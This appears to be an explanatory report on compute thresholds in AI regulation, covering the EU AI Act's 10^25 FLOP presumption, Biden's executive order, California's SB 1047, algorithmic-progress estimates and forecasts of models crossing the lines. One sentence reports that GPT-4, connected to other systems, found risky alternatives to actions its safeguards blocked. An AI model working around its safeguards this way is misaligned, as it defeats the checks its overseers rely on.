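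A developer's duty to report a model depended only on the total number of operations used to train it, even if the training was split across sites. Section 4.2(b) of the order, which governs developers' own reports, lists "any model" above 10^26 and "any computing cluster" above 10^20 as separate items, and the proposed rule puts "or" between them. An American company that trained a model above 10^26 across five small sites would therefore have had to report it. Harned writes that the 10^26 threshold applied only to training inside a cluster of the size described above, but the section he cites, 4.2(c)(iii), covers only foreign customers of American cloud companies. Under the order's provisional test for those customers, a cloud company would not have had to report one who trained the same model across five small sites.

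### Attempts to revive the thresholds

No law passed in 2025 or 2026 is known to have revived either threshold. California, New York and Illinois adopted only the general threshold. Cluster reporting now appears mainly in proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes reports on large data centers among the four main kinds of duty for AI companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives 10^20 operations per second as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals use.

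The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 differently, treating a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that number and it can generate language. Only general-purpose models can fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. ESM3 generates proteins, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it appears to escape those rules. They want the Commission to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk and to rewrite the guidelines, noting that the Act's criteria for designating such models mention biological sequences as a type of input or output.

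## 2023 to 2024: the EU AI Act draws its line at existing models

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, less than six weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the EU's rules would cover the best models of the day as well as their successors. The Act imposes heavier duties than the order did. The European Commission can exempt individual models above the threshold and add models below it.

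### From no rules for models to 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use, with strict rules for high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants. The developer of an underlying model had little to do under that proposal except cooperate with companies that built on it (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). In December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the member states agreed to extend some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI, though a developer could have avoided them by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, with a version that placed obligations on every foundation model, whatever its level of risk (Tech Policy Press, *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*).

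Spain, which chaired the member states' side of the talks that autumn, proposed a compromise with stricter rules for only the most powerful models. Gulf News reported that negotiators wanted to constrain systems such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. After a meeting on October 24, a deal along these lines seemed close. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper to negotiators, objected that the tiers overlapped and that the proposed thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a young field.

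France, Germany and Italy then opposed any binding rules for foundation models. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023), their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies. France and Germany, home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, feared putting their own providers at a competitive disadvantage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said that leaving foundation models to later implementing acts might break the deadlock but was not what he wanted (Mangin, in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). On November 19 the Commission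 circulated a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

Compute entered these talks late. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26 but doesn't say who favored which. At Meta's training efficiency and October 2026 rental prices, 10^21 operations cost about $1,900, so a threshold at that level would have covered student projects. A threshold of 10^26 would have matched the American one and covered no known model. By December 7, a compromise text automatically classified models above 10^25 as "systemic" (Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023)), and negotiators reached political agreement the next day.

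The European Commission explained the number soon afterwards in a set of questions and answers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The threshold was meant to cover the most advanced models of the time, which the Commission identified as GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It argued that extra obligations were reasonable because nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP well enough, and because these models could pose systemic risks. It called FLOP a "first proxy" for capability and said the threshold could later go up or down.

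Hacker (2023), a law professor who otherwise found the duties fairly comprehensive, objected the day after the deal that the threshold was too high, because only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models were above it. The Commission agreed on roughly which models it covered but thought that was enough. The small number of models covered may also have helped to win over France and Germany, since both models the Commission named came from American companies, but no official is known to have given this as a reason.

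### How a model comes under the rules

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Benchmarks and other technical tools are supposed to establish whether a model has them. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm specific to such capabilities. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, mention making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of autonomous models.

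Kutterer finds these definitions circular because each refers to the others. She also doubts that many risks are specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed a dozen kinds of risk, but most had already appeared in smaller models. The new one came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

The compute threshold makes it possible to apply Article 51 without settling any of this. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to run a benchmark first.

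Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The second trigger matters because 20,000 H100 chips can perform 10^25 operations in about 14 days. If the deadline ran only from when the model reached the threshold, the notice for a run just above that size could arrive two weeks after training ended. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, expects discussions with providers to start early in development.

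In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the category, for example because it falls short of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument, but if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that postponed its risk assessment while waiting for an answer would therefore risk being in breach of those duties.

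Kutterer traces this rebuttal procedure to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. Microsoft and Apple had used that law's version to argue that services such as Bing and iMessage should be exempt from its strictest rules, and the Commission opened four market investigations to examine their arguments. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a company that disputes its designation must go to court. Kutterer suggests that legislators allowed rebuttals because they knew so little about the risks of highly capable models. She expected the vague definitions to encourage providers to submit rebuttals.

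### What the classification changes

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- track and report serious incidents;
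- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Classification as a systemic-risk model also removes an exemption for free and open-source models, whose developers can usually skip much of the documentation. *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, a page on general-purpose AI (GPAI) from the Austrian regulator RTR, gives Llama 3.1 405B as an example of an open model above the threshold. Meta released it in July 2024, about a week before the Act entered into force. The Commission warns that providers of such models may have to address risks before release, because it is hard to add safeguards to a model that anyone can download and modify.

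The other exception covers internal use. If a company builds its own system on an ordinary general-purpose model and uses it only for internal processes, the Act might not treat the model as being on the market. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the threshold can matter even to a developer that uses its best model only internally.

### Adding models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

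- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost, duration and energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
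- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

The list covers both what a model can do and how many people depend on it, so a popular model could qualify on impact even if it was much less capable than the best models. The presumption about 10,000 business users is narrower than the one about compute because it establishes only the model's reach. The Commission must still weigh the other criteria before deciding.

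Heim and Koessler find it unclear what "equivalent" capabilities or impact means, and regard compute as the most concrete basis for putting a model in the category. But compute is a poor guide for some models. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The Act does not presume that such a model poses systemic risk, however well it performs, but the Commission could designate it.

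### The cost of choosing the wrong number

If a threshold is a fixed cut-off, any error in it stays until someone changes the law. A number that is too low burdens harmless models, and a number that is too high lets dangerous ones escape. Under the EU's system, the Commission can correct either error for one model at a time. The two corrections work differently, however:

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Below 10^25 FLOP |
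|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The Act presumes systemic risk | The Act presumes nothing |
| Who has to make the case | The provider | The Commission, sometimes prompted by the scientific panel |
| What the case must show | The model lacks high-impact capabilities or otherwise poses no systemic risk | The model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models |
| When duties start | When the model meets the threshold | When the Commission designates the model |

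When a model is above the threshold, the burden of proof falls on the company that trained it, which has the test results and a reason to present them. The Commission has to notice a model below the threshold, gather evidence and defend its decision. This suggests it is safer to set the threshold too low than too high, because a provider can rebut a mistaken presumption, while a dangerous model below the threshold might go unnoticed for months.

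Designation also gives the Commission little early warning. Most of the evidence listed in Annex XIII, such as benchmark results and user numbers, is available only after the model has been trained. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10^24 operations has no duty under the threshold to tell the Commission, which would probably learn of the model's capabilities only after its release. The exact threshold therefore still matters for any risk that arises during training.

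Rebuttals take work to review, and that work grows with the number of models above the line. Reviewing the arguments for two or three models a year is manageable, but reviewing them for dozens would take up staff who could be examining the most capable models. The provider also has to prepare its case, and a small company might find it cheaper to accept the duties than to dispute them.

How easily a model can win an exemption also depends on which models count as "the most advanced". Heim and Koessler read the phrase as referring to the best models at any given time, because legislators who meant the best models of 2023 or 2024 would have named a date. The Commission likewise describes the category as changing with the state of the art. On that reading, a model just above 10^25 FLOP has a stronger case for exemption each year, as better models appear. If the comparison were with GPT-4, almost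 any competent new model above the line would be denied an exemption.

Heim and Koessler broadly approve of the EU's design. They see compute as a first filter, and a rebuttable presumption fits that view because a provider can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The duty to reduce risks seems to go beyond a first filter, but they think the detailed rules can solve this by requiring more for models that do worse in evaluations.

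### A line at the frontier and a line above it

The Commission thought GPT-4's capabilities were not well enough understood, and saw this as a reason to include the model. Scott Wiener, who defended the American threshold in California, thought many existing models were understood well enough to leave out. No large-scale disaster is known to have come from GPT-4, which favors Wiener's view of that model, but the Commission had only nine months of public use to go on when it defended its threshold.

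A threshold set at the level of existing frontier models lets a regulator start practicing on real models immediately, without having to guess when the first one will arrive. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25 FLOP. They counted at least three more based on outside estimates: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5. The American threshold still covered only planned models.

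A threshold set at the frontier soon falls behind it. The 10^25 threshold was about 48% of GPT-4's estimated compute when negotiators chose it, but only 2% of the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released a month before the duties took effect in August 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. It had been chosen to single out the leading companies but had started to cover others well behind them. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

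The Act's timetable made this worse. The American order required reports within 90 days, but the EU's first duties took effect almost 20 months after its political agreement. The European threshold covered leading companies at once in principle, but they had time to train another generation of models before they had to comply.

### Application since August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Two weeks earlier, the Commission published guidelines on who must comply, partly in response to companies' complaints about the regulatory burden (Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025)). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply. By then, GPT-4 and the first Gemini, the two models the Commission used to explain its compute threshold, will be more than three years old and may no longer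 be offered.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission and member states approved. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by the time the duties began. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

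Providers send notifications directly to the AI Office, along with any argument for exemption, so outsiders can't tell from the list of signatories which models providers have notified or whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption.

The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules with fines. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

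Until then the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about compliance. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office expected these discussions to intensify after August 2026 and planned to use its formal powers where they fell short.

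## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the argument over how long a compute line can last

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill used the federal threshold of 10^26 operations but attached much heavier duties to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. By then researchers were already arguing about whether any fixed amount of compute could identify dangerous models, and if so, for how many years.

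### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, even if they owned their chips or had negotiated a discount.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would also have had a covered model of its own if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Few companies would have reached that compute threshold. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of the compute of the original training run, and the highest share they know of, apart from one small robotics model, is about 14%. For an original model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold was about 30%. The $10 million condition would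 rarely have mattered, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $57 million at Meta's training efficiency and October 2026 rental prices.

The bill called copies and smaller adaptations "covered model derivatives" and required the original developer to take reasonable care that these were safe too. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That condition, which may have been a drafting mistake, would have excluded most fine-tuned copies.

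Biden's order required only reports, but SB 1047 regulated how companies trained and released models. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026. Operators of large computing clusters had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

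### What the cost condition did

A model had to meet both conditions, so the $100 million test could exempt models above 10^26 operations but could never bring in models below it. The smallest amount of training compute that the bill covered was therefore:

the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million × operations per dollar)

The price of compute determined whether the cost condition exempted any models. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the bill's $100 million threshold. At Meta's efficiency and October 2026 prices, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, so the condition would have had no effect.

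As compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it and the effective threshold rises. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, and starting from the price they use, the threshold would have reached about 3.8 × 10^26 operations after three years and 1.4 × 10^27 after seven. The bill also adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation from 2026, which would have raised the threshold slightly further. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million would have stayed.

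The cost condition would have protected small developers well, because a start-up that spent $20 million on training would never have been covered, however cheap 10^26 operations became. It would have done much less to limit the number of covered models from large companies. Over three years it would have raised the threshold 2.7-fold, while fivefold annual growth would have made the largest training runs 125 times bigger.

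### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom's main objection to a size-based rule, in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

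The point about small models is correct, as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn showed, but by itself it supports adding rules for specialized models, not exempting large ones. The complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. The bill's assessments concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters, and a developer could release a model that posed no such risk. The developer would still have needed the audits, the protocol and the ability to shut the model down, whatever people used it for.

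In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law may be justified. He called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but did not say how a regulator should decide which systems to examine.

### The case against compute as a guide to risk

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, had raised many of the technical objections that July in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

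Part of the evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the typical best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from text written by a stronger one. New architectures can also change the relationship between compute and performance, as the transformer did for language models.

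These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they rank models by parameter count and leave out the number of training tokens. They do show that a rule based on parameter count alone would become outdated.

Hooker's argument about prediction seems stronger. To justify a threshold of 10^26, a regulator would need to know roughly which dangerous abilities appear at that level of compute. Scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, follow a smooth trend, but others improve erratically. Hooker concludes that nobody has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

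Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based on the essay, adds that capability is a poor guide to risk. A model that searches a historical archive is less dangerous than a similar one that summarizes patients' medical notes. The primer compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, without asking whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. It also warns that developers might keep training compute just under a threshold and improve the model by other means. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a blog post, argues that thresholds give companies one more reason to find methods that use less compute. That incentive is probably small compared with the money they already save by using less compute.

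Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts itself. Fixed cut-offs work for things like birth weight, which hardly changes from year to year, but the compute used in AI does change. The EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median, so the line moves with incomes. A regulator could similarly examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The regulator would then have some models to practice on every year. But most of the measures would be available only after training, and the regulator would have to score many models to find the few worth examining.

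### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this, but they think Hooker's essay lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which in their view is only to select models for closer examination. American environmental regulators likewise carry out a full ecological risk assessment only where a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. A crude measure can justify light or temporary requirements, such as notifying the government and running tests, but burdensome or permanent ones need better evidence. Most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

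The alternatives are worse as first filters, mainly because they come too late or take too much work. Capability test results can also change with small differences in wording, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. This would address the complaint that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it, and Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now.

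Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, applies this reasoning to Newsom's objection. Measuring the actual risks of every system, regardless of size, would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would struggle to pay for them. Transformer concedes that a compute threshold would miss some dangerous models that universal testing might catch.

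A threshold needs to be more accurate when it triggers heavier obligations. As *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out, if a law only requires developers to register large models, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork, whereas restrictions on deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis. SB 1047 fell between these two cases. Its ban on release depended on a risk assessment, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but compute and cost alone triggered the audits and the shutdown requirement. Hooker's objections are therefore stronger against SB 1047 than against Biden's order.

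### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

Both sides agreed that a fixed threshold would need updating, largely because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. The faster that progress is, the sooner models trained with less than a threshold like 10^26 operations can reach the capabilities it was meant to catch.

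The standard estimate in 2024 came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all on a few standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law to them:

loss = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model, and A, B, α and β are constants. The "effective" quantities are the actual parameter and token counts multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's publication date, so a model from 2023 gets more out of each parameter and token than one from 2015. The fitted growth rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

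Suppose that some capability first requires 10^26 operations, and that the requirement halves every eight months. After t months it will be:

10^26 × (1/2)^(t ÷ 8)

Over three years, the requirement halves four and a half times, which divides it by about 23. It falls below the European threshold of 10^25 operations after about 27 months and reaches 4.4 × 10^24, less than half that threshold, at the end of the third year. At the October 2026 price used above, the cost falls from $190 million to about $8.4 million, even if chips become no cheaper.

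The real rate could be very different. Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text after pre-training, so they left out gains from fine-tuning and from prompting a model to reason step by step. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows a reduction that large. They warn that some methods help only at large scale, and they report no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

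*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this caution. At 2023 compute levels, it attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the transformer, and most of the rest to a better division of compute between parameters and data. Gains were far smaller for small models. If progress comes in rare jumps, a constant halving time may be badly wrong for any given three-year period.

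Several later estimates are nevertheless close to the 2024 figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold based on the prices of open models. Studies that use benchmark scores tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions of 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few data points.

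The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The paper tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. A subjectively weighted average gives 60-fold a year and the median gives 16-fold. The researcher expects 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low, because the threefold estimate ignores distillation and post-training.

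The table applies several of these rates to a capability that required 10^26 operations at the start.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 6.3-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 10^23 |
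| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At Meta's training speed, a single H100 could perform the 4.6 × 10^20 operations in the last row in about two weeks. It is hard to believe that anyone could train a model that way to match one trained with 10^26 operations, so a 60-fold yearly reduction probably can't continue for three years. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 overview from Epoch AI, concludes that the yearly reduction is at least severalfold and possibly tenfold or more. A tenfold reduction would lower the compute needed for a given capability from the American threshold to the European one in a year.

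### Too many models above, or dangerous models below

A threshold can become outdated because too many ordinary models exceed it, as has begun to happen in the EU. Regulators then spend their time on models that pose little new risk. The remedy is to raise the threshold.

Algorithmic progress can also make a compute threshold outdated by letting developers train dangerous models using less compute than the threshold specifies. The remedy is to lower the threshold.

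Both problems get worse at the same time, so no single adjustment solves them. A regulator that set a threshold of 10^26 in 2024 would have to raise it to 1.25 × 10^28 by 2027 to keep pace with fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs. To keep covering the same capability, with compute requirements halving every eight months, it would have to lower the threshold to 4.4 × 10^24. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,800.

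Lowering the threshold also brings in smaller companies. If $8.4 million is enough to train a covered model, many start-ups will have one, including some that can't afford to comply. Heim and Koessler therefore describe algorithmic progress as a possible dilemma for regulators, since it gives them reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. SB 1047's cost condition addressed only the burden on small developers. In three years, on the same assumptions, $100 million would buy 2.7 times as many operations, and each operation would achieve 23 times as much. A model just under the cost limit could then be as capable as one that would have cost about $6 billion in 2024.

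The right correction depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to find abilities that no model has had before should rise with the compute used to train the largest models, while one meant to control an ability known to be dangerous should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold may not need to fall as fast as algorithms improve, because society may also get better at defending itself. They expect a precautionary threshold like the American one to rise as people learn which models are safe, and suggest reviewing it at least every couple of months.

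### Why defenders expected the largest runs to come first

Algorithmic progress helps large developers as well as small ones. A company with 100 times as much compute can use the same improved methods, so its models should still be ahead. On this view, a small model gains a dangerous ability only after a larger one has had it for some time, so testing the largest models would give the earliest warning. Transformer notes that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

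A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that researchers have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances. Ho and colleagues estimate that compute scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement in text prediction they studied, and algorithms for the rest. Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements made after pre-training would let a model skip several generations and match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Some of these techniques also work better on larger models.

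The argument is weaker for specialized models, which can be dangerous without being good at anything else. It also assumes that developers use roughly similar amounts of compute to run their models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could match one above it if it used much more compute for each answer. This has limits, because a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times as much. Transformer had already raised the problem in 2024, after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference, towards the threshold.

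Even if dangerous capabilities do appear first in the largest models, regulators may have little time to notice the danger and respond. A capability that first appears at 10^26 operations becomes achievable with 10^25 after 27 months if the compute required halves every eight months, but after less than seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold has to be lowered once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than it specifies. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model, regulation based on compute would probably stop being feasible.

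## 2025: forecasts of how many models will cross the lines

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations and 81 would exceed the American threshold of 10^26. A month later, Epoch AI projected more than 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030. Counts since then fit the 10^25 forecast fairly well. There is less evidence on 10^26, but it suggests that Epoch AI expected too many models too soon.

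### Dividing a year's compute among models

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute that developers use for training in a year, and project how fast it will grow. They then divide each year's total among models of different sizes and count the models above each threshold. The arithmetic works roughly like this:

models in a size range = total training compute × share going to that range ÷ average compute per model

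As a made-up example, suppose developers use 4 × 10^27 operations in a year, and a quarter of that goes to models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. If those models average 2.5 × 10^26 each, there are four of them.

Kumar and Manning based the shares on how developers divided their compute between 2017 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's database of notable models. They fitted their forecast to those data and began it with 2024, although that year was over when they published. The data predate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which may have changed how developers divide their compute.

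For the end of 2028, the method gives a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. At the medians, about half of the models above the European threshold would also exceed the American one. Kumar and Manning also expect more new models to exceed a fixed threshold each year than the year before.

The top of each interval is about three times the bottom, partly because nobody knows how fast total training compute will grow, and partly because the same total can produce very different counts. If one company puts half of a year's compute into a single run, less is left for everyone else, and fewer models cross the line. Small changes in how compute is divided among models could therefore change the counts a lot, and there are only seven years of data from which to estimate that pattern.

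### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run of each year instead of the total. It estimates the size of that run from the cost of the cluster, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run.

Epoch AI's starting values show how this works. It put the largest cluster at the start of 2025 at about $3 billion. An H100 with its share of servers and networking cost $24,000 to $48,000, so at $36,000 each the money would buy about 83,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 100 days, the run comes to:

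83,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI considers the first model in its data to exceed 10^26. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year, speed per dollar 1.3-fold and the length of runs initially 1.13-fold. Together these multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6 that Epoch AI uses.

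Epoch AI also projects the number of notable models each year and the number trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For the rest, it uses the distribution of training compute since 2010, in which a few models are near the top and many used far less. It then samples at random from the resulting distribution and counts how many models exceed each threshold.

Epoch AI ran its forecast for three scenarios. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative one, disappointing progress makes investment level off once the clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive one, investors come to expect widespread automation and many companies train models near the frontier.

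| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

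The aggressive scenario is hard to believe because training all of its models in 2030 would take about 700 gigawatts of power, while Epoch AI expected AI data centers worldwide to have about 100 gigawatts for all purposes. Epoch AI had already halved the scenario's largest investment, from about $2 trillion, because the first version needed even more power. It calls the result plausible but unlikely.

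The conservative scenario is more informative for a regulator who doubts the AI boom will last. It assumes that spending stalls and only one or two companies stay at the frontier, yet the total above the American threshold of 10^26 still reaches 61 models by 2030.

Early in the period, the projection depends most on how many models are close to the largest run. By 2030 this hardly matters, because 10^26 operations is so far below the frontier that most models above it are not near the top. The total number of models and the spread of their sizes then matter more. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

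Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These are decent results for a period that includes the rise of large language models. But the test was easier than the real forecast because it extrapolated training compute directly, without predicting investment first.

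### Why the two forecasts differ

Part of the gap between 81 models and more than 200 arises because Kumar and Manning's figure is for the end of 2028, a year before Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 80 models by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 140 at the end of 2028, which is well above Kumar and Manning's median but just inside their 90% interval.

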